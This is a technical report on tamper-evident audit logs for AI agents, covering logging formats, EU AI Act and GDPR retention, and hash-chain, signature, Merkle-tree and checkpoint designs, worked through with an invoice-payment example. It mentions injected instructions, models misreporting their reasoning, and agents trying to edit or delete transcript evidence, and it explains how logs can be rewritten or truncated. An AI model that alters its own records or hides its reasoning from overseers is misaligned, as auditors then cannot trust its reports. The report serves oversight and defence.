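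OpenTelemetry's conventions already cover much of what happens in a tool call. *Gen AI*, the list of fields on the project's main site, includes the agent, the conversation, the messages, and each tool call's name, arguments and result. According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor's account of successive versions, the details of tool calls were added in version 1.38. The list has no fields for approvals, policy versions, state versions or compaction, although the new repository may add some. The result field applies only when a call succeeds, so a refused call needs a separate field. Software may also shorten the messages it records, and an auditor would need to know when it did.

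The IETF draft known as AIMS deals with how agents prove their identity and obtain permissions. It began as *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), which an IETF working group then adopted and replaced with a draft of its own. In the July 2026 version, Kasselman and colleagues require audit events to record at least seven items:

1. the agent's authenticated identifier
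2. the user or system it acts for, if there is one
3. the resource or tool
4. the requested action and the authorization decision
5. a timestamp and an identifier that links related events
6. any risk assessment that influenced the decision
7. any revocation or corrective step, and its cause

This list covers authorization better than OpenTelemetry's does, but as Zhao and colleagues point out, it omits the arguments that determine what an action does. For invoice 4711, a record with only these items could show that the accounts agent, acting for the accounts department, had permission to change an invoice's status. It would not show which invoice or which status, so nobody could compare the action with A-118. It may be reasonable for AIMS, as a framework for identity and authorization, to leave such details to each application, but a firm that records only the minimum can't test a rule about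 particular payments.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), an individual draft from March, proposes a complete record format. The format has a required outcome field, which can be "denied", and a separate record type for delegation. But for tool calls, it requires a hash of the arguments instead of the arguments themselves.

| Information | OpenTelemetry | AIMS minimum | Sharif's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
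| Arguments of a tool call | Yes | No | Hash only |
| Identifier of the approval | No | No | No |
| Refused action | No dedicated field | Authorization decision | Outcome "denied" |
| Policy applied | No | No | Optional reference, for decisions |
| Delegation | Agent calls | User or system represented | Separate record type |
| Compaction | No | No | No separate record type |

None of the three is enough alone for session S-2291, but a firm can use them alongside a fuller format. Shah and Kathrotia note that a runtime can send their records through existing tracing software as additional spans, the timed entries that make up a trace. Many tracing systems keep only a sample of runs to save space, so the firm would have to exempt audit records from sampling.

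### The test on 240 runs

Shah and Kathrotia compared their format with two simpler logs on the 240 constructed runs they used to test their middleware. The 120 faulty runs covered six types of fault, with 20 runs per type:

- an injected instruction with a false statement of its source
- a constraint lost in compaction
- a memory that gained authority in consolidation
- an approval reused after a rollback
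- a model-server cache left in place after a rollback
- a second agent that exceeded its permissions or received unsuitable data

| Log available to the checker | Faulty runs detected | Benign runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle spans in OpenTelemetry's style | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Full format, checks by code | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
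| Full format, with model-based checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The lifecycle spans contained no lasting record of approvals, so the checker flagged privileged actions that the user had approved. The tool-call log avoided these false alarms but missed reused approvals, old caches and faults that passed through memory.

Shah and Kathrotia also removed parts of the full format and measured how often the checker still found the faulty step. The rate fell from 98.3% to 48.3% without the links between inputs and outputs, to 65.0% without approval and cache information, and to 83.3% without comparisons of text before and after rewriting.

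Shah and Kathrotia chose the faults themselves, so these results don't show which fields matter most in practice. The three drops, of 60, 40 and 18 runs, seem to reflect how many of the six fault types depended on each part of the record (roughly three, two and one). If half of the planted faults had involved approvals, the approval fields would have looked more important. The test does show that a checker can't find these faults without the corresponding fields. Shah and Kathrotia say the format still needs broader testing with live models on production systems.

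### Size and speed

Recording adds little delay. Over 20,000 calls to Shah and Kathrotia's middleware, seven of the eight kinds of record took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds. The eighth, compaction, took 81.6 microseconds because the middleware had to compare identifiers before and after. Nian and colleagues report a median of 8.3 milliseconds for Aegis, a firewall that members of their group built. This delay is hundreds of times longer because it also includes a network request, a scan of the arguments and a policy decision. Both delays are small compared with a model call, which Nian and colleagues put at 1 to 30 seconds.

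The records in Shah and Kathrotia's test averaged 524 bytes. The invoice record would take perhaps 2 kilobytes, because it contains readable arguments and more fields. Suppose the firm runs 1,000 sessions a day with 200 records each, or 200,000 records a day:

| What the firm stores | Assumed size per record | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact records | 524 bytes | 105 MB | 38 GB |
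| Records like the one for invoice 4711 | 2 KB | 400 MB | 146 GB |
| Full text of prompts and results, in addition | 20 KB | 4 GB | 1.5 TB |
| A screenshot with every record, in addition | 500 KB | 100 GB | 36.5 TB |

The first row uses the measured average, and the other sizes are assumptions for illustration. A firm can easily afford to keep the records themselves, so the cost depends mainly on how much of the surrounding content it keeps.

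### Full content or hashes

Shah and Kathrotia keep identifiers, hashes and labels in the record and put long text in a separate store with restricted access or encryption. This keeps records small and lets the firm apply stricter access rules to sensitive content. If the firm deletes the text, however, it can use the hash only to verify a copy that someone else has kept.

Sharif's draft goes further and replaces even short arguments with hashes to protect privacy. For invoice 4711, an auditor would lose useful evidence because the invoice number can't be read from the hash. The protection would be limited, because someone who knew the format could hash every invoice number with the status "paid" until one matched. A keyed hash prevents such guessing by anyone without the key, and Shah and Kathrotia suggest one for sensitive identifiers.

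A sensible compromise is to store in full any argument that determines the effect of a call, such as an invoice number, amount, recipient or new status, and to store pointers to documents and long tool results. The firm must also keep the source text for as long as any memory derived from it remains in use. Otherwise, an auditor tracing a payment back to the supplier's PDF would find only a hash of the missing text.

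### The model's stated reasoning

Some models write an explanation before they act. Sharif's draft has an optional field for a hash of this text, and the firm could also keep the text itself. The text is evidence that the model wrote the explanation before acting, but not that the explanation describes why it acted. Shah and Kathrotia have runtime code write every record because a model may misreport what it read or why it did something.

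The model's reasoning text can still help an investigator decide where to look. If the accounts agent wrote "the PDF confirms that the manager approved", the investigator would check the PDF for an injected instruction. The observation record would show whether any such instruction was in the prompt. The firm should label the reasoning as model output and store it apart from the approval and validation fields, and no rule check should rely on it. A hash alone has little value here, because the investigator needs to read the reasoning.

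### Screenshots

An agent that operates a website or desktop program may act on a screenshot instead of text. Shah and Kathrotia recommend recording a hash of each screenshot and the regions that software detected in it, such as buttons. The action record then contains the element or coordinates that the agent clicked and a reference to the screenshot.

The firm has to keep the original screenshots, because it can't capture the same screen again once the page has changed. They may also be the only evidence of an attack. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which agents clicked on deceptive pop-ups in most trials. A text log of such a session could include the coordinates of the click but not the pop-up that prompted it. To save space, the runtime can store only the relevant region or the differences between successive screenshots. It can also remove personal data before archiving, but an auditor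 then has to trust that this didn't remove evidence.

### Flooding

Injected text could lead an agent to make thousands of pointless tool calls, burying the important records or filling the log's buffer until the runtime starts losing entries. Shah and Kathrotia leave this problem open. Sharif's draft limits the size of each record, recommending at most 64 KB and requiring validators to reject anything over 256 KB, but it doesn't limit the number of records. The size limit can also cause the log to lose a whole event if a tool returns a huge result and the validator rejects the record. The runtime should store oversized content separately and put its hash in a small record.

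The runtime can reduce the damage by limiting the number of tool calls in a session and reserving log capacity for actions, approvals and refusals. It can also combine identical low-risk events into one record with a count and the first and last times. If it still has to drop events, it should record how many and during which period. When the reserved capacity runs out, the runtime should block payments, as it would if the disk were full.

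## Legal duties, standards, retention and personal data

In the European Union, the AI Act sets a minimum retention period for the logs of some AI systems, while data protection law limits what personal data those logs may contain and how long it may be kept.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, Annex III lists the uses in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Annex I lists the product-safety laws, which cover products such as medical devices. Paying suppliers is not an Annex III use, so the logging duties probably don't apply to the accounts agent. They probably would if the firm used the same runtime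 to screen job applicants.

Article 12 covers system design. The 2024 text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The recorded events must help people recognize when the system presents a risk or has changed substantially, and monitor it after sale and in use. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result.

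Article 12 provides no such list for a hiring agent. It also doesn't mention approvals, refused actions or tamper evidence. As Zhao and colleagues observe, it requires recording but doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

Two other articles govern retention. Article 19, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, covers providers, who develop a system and put it on the market. Article 26(6), in the European Commission's *Article 26*, covers deployers, who use the system. Providers and deployers must both keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months long, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law requires.

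Each party has to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". An agent's records may be spread across the firm that runs it, the runtime's vendor and the model provider, so their contracts should state which records each one keeps. The ten-year period in Article 18 applies to technical documentation and related certificates, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping* shows, and not to logs.

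None of these logging duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) delays them until 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, less than a week before the original start date of 2 August.

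Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent whose model and tools change every few months may soon lose the exemption.

### Unfinished standards and general audit controls

Two standards are meant to supply the detail missing from Article 12. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) says ISO/IEC 24970 covers capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. It is not final, and Zhao and colleagues report that it had been at stage 50.20, part of the final-draft stage, since 28 August 2026, although ISO's page had listed it as "Under publication" in June.

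Like ISO/IEC 24970, the European draft prEN 18229-1 covers logging, and *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) connects both to Article 12 of the EU AI Act. The European draft was open for comment in June and "Under Approval" on 29 September. A separate project would adopt ISO/IEC 24970 itself in Europe, and iTeh Standards' January listing, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, gave June 2027 as the planned publication date. The European Union named late standards as one reason for postponing the Act's high-risk rules.

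Following either standard will be voluntary. However, if the Commission cites a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers who follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, whereas following a draft creates no such presumption.

A firm that wants finished requirements now can use SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). US federal agencies must apply controls from it, and other organizations can adopt them. Its audit controls apply to any information system, with or without AI.

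| Control | Requirement | For invoice 4711 |
|---|---|---|
| AU-3, record content | Type, time, place, source and outcome of the event, and the identities involved | Record 41 has these, plus the arguments and approval |
| AU-9, protection | Prevent unauthorized reading, changing or deleting of audit information | The agent has no access to the log |
| AU-10, non-repudiation | Evidence that a person, or a process acting for them, performed a specified action | The manager signs approval A-118 with a private key |
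| AU-11, retention | Keep records for a set period that supports investigations and meets legal duties | The firm adopts a written schedule |

AU-10 is the hardest to meet. If the runtime signs a record that names user 207, the signature shows that the runtime wrote the record, but not that the manager approved anything. The keyed hash in aiAuthZ does not solve this, because the gateway shares the user's key. Kodathala acknowledges that the design lacks the non-repudiation of a public-key signature.

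NIST has no finished logging standard for agents. In August 2025 it proposed overlays that would adapt SP 800-53 to AI, with separate versions for single agents and groups of agents. Its 2026 draft on AI documentation, AI 300-1, covers datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work, and AI 200-2 covers evaluation.

Internet-Drafts have the least force. A "MUST" in AIMS or in Sharif's draft is a requirement for conforming implementations and creates no legal duty. Sharif's draft is also an unreliable guide to the law. It attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12 instead of Articles 19 and 26(6), and it wrongly claims that Article 12 requires logging to follow recognized standards. Its stated expiry date was 29 September 2026.

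### Keeping evidence while limiting personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to keep only the personal data they need for their purpose, and only for as long as they need it. People can also ask an organization to erase their data. An append-only log makes these limits and erasure requests difficult to meet because it is designed to stop anyone from removing entries.

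The right to erasure has exceptions, for example for data that the firm must keep by law or needs for a legal claim. The firm could therefore usually refuse to erase a recent invoice from a self-employed supplier. The exceptions are less likely to cover a colleague's medical news in an email that the agent read while looking for the invoice.

For remote biometric identification, the AI Act requires the log to identify the people who verified a match. This contradicts Sharif's argument that the Act's record-keeping rules do not require anyone to retain personal data. For most other systems, the firm has more choice about which personal data to remove and how.

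| Method | What an auditor can still do | What the auditor loses |
|---|---|---|
| Redact a field | Read the other fields | The value, and the answer to any rule that depends on it |
| Replace a value with a keyed hash | See that two records contain the same value; test a suspected value with the key holder's help | The value itself, and the ability to test suspected values once the key is gone |
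| Encrypt the payload and later destroy its key | Read everything until then; afterwards, read the record without its payload | The full text, in every copy encrypted under that key |
| Delete the payload but keep its hash | Verify the chain, and check any copy that someone else kept | The full text, unless such a copy exists |

Redaction is simplest before the runtime computes the record's hash. If someone later blanks out a name in record 41, the chain breaks at record 42 and a lawful redaction looks like tampering. To allow later redaction, the runtime can hash each sensitive field separately, together with a random value, and compute the record's hash from those hashes. The firm can then delete the name and its random value but keep the field's hash, and the record still verifies. Free text remains a problem because redaction software may miss a name or remove an invoice number that looks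 like a telephone number.

If the log stores a keyed hash of each bank account number, an auditor could see that two payments went to the same account without reading the number. Someone other than the log's readers should hold the key. Changing the key every year limits the damage from a leak, but the auditor can't match this year's payments to last year's. A keyed hash usually remains personal data under the GDPR as long as somebody can link it back to a person.

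Destroying an encryption key makes the encrypted data unreadable in backups too, provided no copy of the key survives there. The firm needs a separate key for each person or session. Kodathala's gateway encrypts its sensitive content under a single master key, so destroying that key would erase everyone's data. Under any arrangement, erasing a document about two people for one of them also removes it for the other.

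Kodathala calls his retention method crypto-erasure, but it deletes payloads instead of destroying keys. Each row's hash covers the decision and a digest of the content, not the encrypted content itself, so the gateway can delete old payloads, keep the rows and still verify the chain. It also appends a record of the redaction so that an auditor can distinguish planned deletion from missing data. Someone could still guess a short message and check the guess against a plain digest, so the gateway should include a random value when hashing the message and delete that value with the payload.

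Sharif's draft instead replaces the whole record with a "tombstone", which keeps the record's identifier, time and position and gives a reason for the deletion. The tombstone also includes the original record's hash, so that the checker accepts the break in the chain. Replacing the whole record loses more evidence than deleting a payload. The tombstone keeps the type of action but sets the outcome to "success", even if the original record showed that the runtime refused a payment. Any original signature stays in place, but nobody can verify it without the deleted text.

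An operator could delete the record of an embarrassing payment and cite the GDPR in the tombstone that replaces it. The firm should therefore require a second person to approve each deletion and append a signed record of who approved it and why.

### Logs that expire before anyone looks

A retention period has to be longer than the time it takes someone to notice a problem. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue says that when her team arrives to investigate employees' unapproved use of AI, the firewall records of connections to AI services have frequently expired. She says these records are often the clearest evidence of what data left the company. Some clients have taken three days to discover that they could not find their logs or had never stored them. Her account is based on her own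 cases, and her company sells such investigations, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover a particular AI system or that someone knows how to retrieve its logs. A firm can test this by asking its staff to produce one complete session from several months ago, including the text that the records point to.

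The model provider's logs are a poor backup for the firm's own. Providers set their own retention periods, which differ between products and contracts. OpenAI's published default in 2025 was to keep the API logs it used to detect misuse for up to 30 days, and some customers could arrange for no retention. If the accounts firm discovers in March that an October payment was wrong, the provider may already have deleted the prompts. The runtime should therefore save the text it sends and receives at the time of each call. Deleting the firm's copy doesn't delete the provider's, so the contract also needs to cover erasure.

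### Who may read the log

Keeping data longer increases the harm if the wrong person reads it. Auditors and security staff can have read-only access to the records. To open an encrypted payload, they should have to give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the runtime should record that they opened it. Developers can usually debug the agent from traces that contain less personal data and expire sooner.

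The agent should have no access to the log, even to read it. Reading old entries could put a supplier's injected instruction back into the prompt or reveal one supplier's data during another's session.

Authorities may also examine logs to establish whether a high-risk system complies with the law, according to datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*. Officials of the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, may copy records when they inspect an operator. The firm should therefore be able to export a session without handing over the whole archive.

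Sharif recommends identifying human operators by a pseudonym or role, and record 41 does this with "user 207". A separate table links the number to the manager's name. The firm has to keep that table for as long as the records that use it, or nobody will be able to tell who approved the payment.

### An illustrative retention schedule

The periods below are examples, not legal advice. They assume that the accounts agent is not a high-risk system, the firm has an annual audit, and local tax law requires it to keep invoices for seven years. The dates apply to material from 6 October 2026, when the runtime wrote record 41.

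| Material | Keep for | Until | Then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging traces | 30 days | 5 November 2026 | Delete |
| Prompts, tool results and model reasoning, encrypted under one key per session | 13 months | 6 November 2027 | Destroy the key and delete the payloads |
| Source text behind a memory still in use | The life of the memory, plus 13 months | Depends on the memory | Destroy the key and delete the text |
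| Audit records, including refusals, deletions and access to payloads | 7 years | 6 October 2033 | Delete the oldest records and keep a log checkpoint for verifying the rest |
| Supplier's PDF, held only in the finance system | 7 years | 6 October 2033 | Delete |
| Approval A-118, payment rules version 12, user table and signature-checking keys | As long as any record refers to them | 6 October 2033 or later | Delete |

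Keeping session text for thirteen months gives the annual auditor a month to read the oldest sessions before their text is deleted. At the sizes assumed for the invoice agent, thirteen months of text would take up about 1.6 TB, and seven years of records about 1 TB. For a high-risk system, keeping traces for 30 days could be too short, because traces may also count as automatically generated logs.

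A firm should suspend deletion of the sessions concerned when there is a dispute, an incident or an order from an authority. The AI Office, for example, can order the operators it supervises to retain whatever data it needs to assess compliance. The firm should record which sessions each suspension covers and set a date to review it, or it may keep everything indefinitely.

A suspension can't recover text that the firm has already deleted. If the supplier disputes the payment in 2029, the auditor will still have the approval, arguments and checks in record 41, but not the full prompt that led the agent to propose the payment.

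## Making changes to the log detectable

Years may pass before anyone relies on a log record, and in that time an intruder, an administrator or the agent itself may try to change it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) cites the independent investigation of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete transcript evidence. Access controls make such changes harder, and cryptography can make them detectable, but a log that passes every check may still contain false entries or lack true ones.

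### A chain over four records

A hash chain ties each record to everything before it. For record *i* with contents *r*ᵢ, the runtime computes

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ)

Here *H* is a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which outputs 32 bytes, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value *h*₀, and the runtime stores each *h*ᵢ beside its record.

The table shows four records from session S-2291, with invented hashes shortened to a few digits. Suppose someone later changes the approver in record 41 from user 207 to user 212 to shift the blame for the payment.

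| Record | Contents, shortened | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | Accounting system reports invoice 4711 as pending | 3ac9…f2 | 3ac9…f2 |
| 40 | Runtime loads payment rules, version 12 | 7be0…51 | 7be0…51 |
| 41 | Invoice 4711: pending → paid, approved by user ~~207~~ 212 | c41d…08 | e870…3d |
| 42 | Proposal P-32 refused | 95e2…6b | 1b5f…a4 |

A checking program recomputes every hash from *h*₀ onwards. Its results match the stored hashes through record 40 and first differ at record 41. Record 42 also fails, although its contents are unchanged, because its hash depends on the hash before it. If the intruder also overwrites the stored hash of record 41 with e870…3d, the first failure moves to record 42.

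Deleting or swapping records in the middle breaks the chain in the same way. Kodathala's gateway numbers its rows, and its checker reports the first break and its type, so an investigator can tell a deleted row from an edited one. The types are a gap in the numbering, a link that does not match the previous row, and a row that does not match its own hash.

The hash depends on the exact bytes of the record. If one program writes an amount as 100 and another writes it as 100.0, a log that nobody has tampered with will fail the check. The audit system in *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) therefore stores events in a deterministic binary format, which fixes the order of fields and the encoding of numbers. Brömme suggests a canonical form of JSON for the same purpose and adds that the rules must also cover timestamps, redactions and attachments.

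### Two attacks on a bare chain

A hash function uses no secret, so anyone who can write to the log can change record 41, recompute its hash and every later one, and store the results. The chain then ends in a different hash, 1b5f…a4 instead of 95e2…6b, but still passes verification.

An attacker can also delete records from the end of the log. If records 41 and 42 disappear, the remaining 40 still form a valid chain. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a security design for agents that work across organizations, reports this weakness in its own log. In a short test, its checker detected forged signatures and changes to an entry's agent identity, model, timestamp, tool or argument hash. It didn't detect deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

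### Signing keys outside the runtime's host

Digital signatures make a recomputed chain detectable, provided the attacker can't reach the private key. If the runtime stores the key on its own machine, an intruder on that machine can sign the rewritten log, so a separate signing service should hold the key. The runtime sends the service a record's number and hash, and the service returns a signature over both.

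The service also has to store the last record number it signed and refuse to sign a second record with a number already used. Otherwise, the intruder could submit the whole rewritten chain and receive new signatures. With this rule, an intruder who controls the runtime can still get false new records signed but can't replace old ones.

Signatures do not expose changes made by whoever controls the signing service. *ATI* signs each entry with the organization's key and acknowledges in its security analysis that anyone holding this key could construct an alternative history that passes verification.

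### Keys that the runtime deletes

A runtime that can't reach a signing service, for example on a laptop that is often offline, has to keep a key on its own machine, but it can limit what a thief could do with that key. Bellare and Yee first defined the property it needs, forward security, which means that breaking in doesn't let an attacker forge records made before the break-in.

A simple version works with keyed hashes. The runtime and a verifier elsewhere begin with the same secret key *k*₁. For each record, the runtime performs these steps:

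1. Compute a keyed hash of *h*ᵢ under the current key *k*ᵢ and store it with the record.
2. Derive the next key, *k*ᵢ₊₁ = *H*(*k*ᵢ).
3. Erase *k*ᵢ.

An intruder who arrives after record 42 finds only *k*₄₃. Forging record 41 requires *k*₄₁, which the intruder can't get from *k*₄₃ without inverting the hash function. The verifier has *k*₁ and can derive every later key to check the log. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a scheme of this kind that also encrypts the entries, so the intruder can't read what the machine logged before the break-in.

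Erasing a key works only if no copy survives. If a backup or a snapshot of the machine contains *k*₄₁, record 41 and every later record are no longer protected. As with any keyed hash, the verifier can also forge records, so later designs use signing keys instead.

Forward security protects only records written before the break-in, and the firm may not know when that was. The intruder can also still truncate the log, for example by deleting records 41 and 42 so that it ends at record 40. The intruder can't then add a valid new record 41, because that would need the erased key. The deletion may therefore go unnoticed if the log stops for good, but it will show if the log keeps growing.

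### Checkpoints held by another party

A log checkpoint contains the number of records, the latest hash and the time. For example, at 09:15 the runtime might send the firm's outside auditor "42 records, 95e2…6b". If someone later alters one of those records and recomputes the chain, the hash at record 42 won't match the checkpoint. If someone cuts the log short before record 42, it will have fewer records than the checkpoint lists. The checkpoint also exposes changes by the operator, who can't edit the auditor's copy.

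Records written since the last checkpoint have no such protection. With one checkpoint a minute and five records a second, up to 300 records are exposed. A checkpoint every ten seconds would reduce that to 50. Brömme recommends setting the interval by risk, so that routine messages wait for the next batch while approvals, privilege changes and calls to outside tools get a checkpoint immediately. For the accounts agent, the runtime could send a checkpoint after every payment. It could also wait for the auditor's receipt before making the payment, but an outage at the auditor would then stop the firm's payments.

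The recipient has to expect checkpoints on a schedule and object when one is late. Otherwise, an operator who controls the timing could delay a checkpoint until after removing an embarrassing record.

### Merkle trees and short proofs

With only a chain, the auditor needs the contents of every record between record 41 and a later checkpoint to connect the two. A million records of 2 KB each would come to about 2 GB, much of it about other suppliers. A Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs, avoids this.

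Let *L*₃₉ to *L*₄₂ be the hashes of the four records. The tree has two levels above them:

*A* = *H*(*L*₃₉ ‖ *L*₄₀)  *B* = *H*(*L*₄₁ ‖ *L*₄₂)  *R* = *H*(*A* ‖ *B*)

The checkpoint contains the root *R*. To prove that record 41 is in the log, the firm hands over the record and an inclusion proof, which here consists of two hashes, *L*₄₂ and *A*. The auditor hashes the record to get *L*₄₁, computes *B* and then *R*, and compares the result with the root in the checkpoint.

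*Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) states that the length of a proof is proportional to the logarithm of the number of records. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of a million records (about 2²⁰) therefore needs a proof of about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

A consistency proof shows that today's log extends yesterday's without altering it. Suppose four more records arrive, with a combined hash *C*, so that the new root is *H*(*R* ‖ *C*). An auditor who kept the old root *R* needs only *C* to check the new one. If the firm had changed record 41 in the meantime, it could not find a *C* that produces the new root from *R*. Larger and less regular logs need more hashes, but the number grows only with the logarithm of the number of records.

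Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, developed a tree of this kind for logs kept by an untrusted party. In their model, that party must prove to auditors that individual events are still present and that the current log is consistent with earlier versions. Crosby and Wallach's software handled more than 1,750 events and 8,000 audits a second on the hardware of the time. Certificate Transparency, which uses public logs to help people detect wrongly issued website certificates, relies on the same kinds of proof.

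Neither proof exposes an operator who keeps two logs. The firm could show one to its auditor and another to the supplier, each with its own root and valid proofs. The auditor and supplier would find out only by comparing checkpoints.

Short proofs also help with confidentiality. In Agent Flight Recorder, the tree covers only hashes and basic metadata, while the full events can be encrypted under separate keys. An auditor who asks about three events out of a thousand receives three keys. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that this limited disclosure depends on cooperation, since a court could order the release of a batch's key, which would decrypt every event in the batch.

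### Integrity levels and the parties they guard against

Nian and colleagues' scale for evidence integrity runs from none to signed and describes the technique a log uses. The last two columns apply the scale to the parties who might alter the accounts agent's log.

| Level | Property | Guards against | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, none | Entries can change without trace | Nobody | Anyone with write access |
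| 1, append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries through the normal interface | The agent, and an intruder limited to that interface | Administrators of the storage |
| 2, hash-chained | A changed entry breaks later links | Accidental damage, and anyone who can edit entries but not recompute the chain | Anyone who can rewrite the whole log |
| 3, signed | A third party can check the log without relying on the original system | Also an intruder on the runtime's host, if the key is elsewhere | Whoever controls the key, usually the operator |

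The scale has no level for a checkpoint held by another party, which is what protects the log from tampering by the operator. A higher level is also not always safer. An intruder with full control of the runtime's machine can rewrite a level 2 log stored there, but may be unable to alter a level 1 log on another host.

A firm can raise the level of old records by signing them later, but the signature protects them only from then on. As Nian and colleagues note, it can't show that nobody changed the records before. If the accounts firm starts signing in November, its signatures can't show whether anyone changed October's records during October.

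### Measurements from agent systems

Agent Flight Recorder combines most of these mechanisms. It chains the events, builds a Merkle tree over each batch of 100, and links each batch's root to the previous root. It publishes the linked roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain together. Bindschaedler and colleagues added the layers one at a time and tampered with a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten positions.

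| Tampering | Plain log | With chain | With Merkle batches | With roots on a ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork (a second history from the same start) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed one position in ten, the last event, which has no successor to expose a change. No untouched log raised an alarm.

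The chain could detect edits and deletions only because the test left the later hashes unchanged. A more careful attacker who recomputed the chain and rebuilt the trees would get past the checks in the middle two columns, leaving only the comparison with the ledger. Bindschaedler and colleagues also say that detecting that the log's end is missing after a break-in requires copies of the log on another machine.

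The reported 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event include the 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes needed to write the same event as plain JSON, so the system added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Roughly one event in a hundred took much longer, about 4 milliseconds to close a batch and about 30 milliseconds when the program also prepared a ledger transaction. A runtime can do that work in the background. On 38 events from real coding sessions, the full system added about 14 microseconds to a baseline of 2.4 microseconds.

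AEGIS, the firewall from Nian and colleagues' group, allows each tool call, blocks it or holds it for human review, and adds a signed, hash-chained record of the decision to its log. Deciding and recording took a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and 1% of 1,000 calls took longer than 23.1 milliseconds. AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Nian and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that such control points are practical, but the figures do not measure how well the log resists tampering.

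Other prototypes isolate the logging step better. *AuditWeave* (2026), an evidence layer for AI-assisted workflows, compares chained records with entries appended to a simple list. *Proof of Execution* (2026) times each stage of checking and recording an agent's action. The systems ran on different machines with different records, so their results are comparable only by order of magnitude.

| System | Operation | Time |
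|---|---|---|
| *AuditWeave* | Add one chained event | 22.4 µs, against 0.24 µs without integrity protection |
| *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* | Add one chained and signed entry | 23.6 µs |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Record one event with all layers | 47.6 µs |
| *Proof of Execution* | Seal one record with a Merkle hash | 0.8 ms, out of 2.7 ms for the whole check |
| AEGIS | Intercept, scan, decide and record | 8.3 ms |

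Beside a model call, even the longest of these delays is small.

### Where to anchor a checkpoint

Anchoring a checkpoint means placing it where the operator can't later change it. The simplest anchor is a person or firm that already has a reason to keep the checkpoint, such as the outside auditor. Kodathala suggests storage that blocks overwriting and deletion for a set period, or a transparency log. Such storage helps against the operator only if someone else controls the account.

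A timestamping service receives a hash and returns it with the time and the service's signature, which proves that the checkpoint existed by then. It doesn't prove that the firm made only one checkpoint, because the service will stamp every version it receives. The firm could get stamps for two histories and later present whichever suited it, or discard its newest stamps and present a shortened log. The firm therefore has to give the stamps to somebody else who keeps them.

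Transparency logs and public ledgers make the submissions visible, so conflicting checkpoints from one firm can come to light if anybody looks.

| Anchor | Who has to be honest | Are conflicting checkpoints visible? | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside auditor | The auditor | Yes, to the auditor | Regular audits |
| Timestamping service | The service | No | Proving a latest possible date |
| Transparency log | The log's operator, or people who monitor it | Yes, if someone monitors | Several firms that accept the same log |
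| Public ledger | Enough of the network to keep it running and final | Yes, for one known account | Disputes with no agreed third party |

The argument for a blockchain is that it can help resolve disputes between organizations. Suppose the supplier also uses an agent, and the two firms disagree about which agent authorized a payment. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that the other anchors require the firms to have agreed beforehand on whose key or service to trust. Anyone can read a public ledger, and the checkpoint survives even if the firm that recorded it goes out of business.

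Using a ledger is hardly less work than agreeing on a timestamping service, because the supplier still has to learn and record the firm's account address before any dispute. In Agent Flight Recorder, the firm publishes this address separately. If verifiers didn't know which account belonged to the firm, it could anchor two histories from two accounts and reveal only one. The ledger also stores only the root, so the records and proofs still have to come from the firm or from whoever holds a copy.

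The tests also don't show that a ledger works better than the alternatives. Bindschaedler and colleagues found that only the version with a ledger allowed neutral verification, but none of the other versions they tested had an outside anchor. They leave a direct comparison with signed digests and timestamps to future work.

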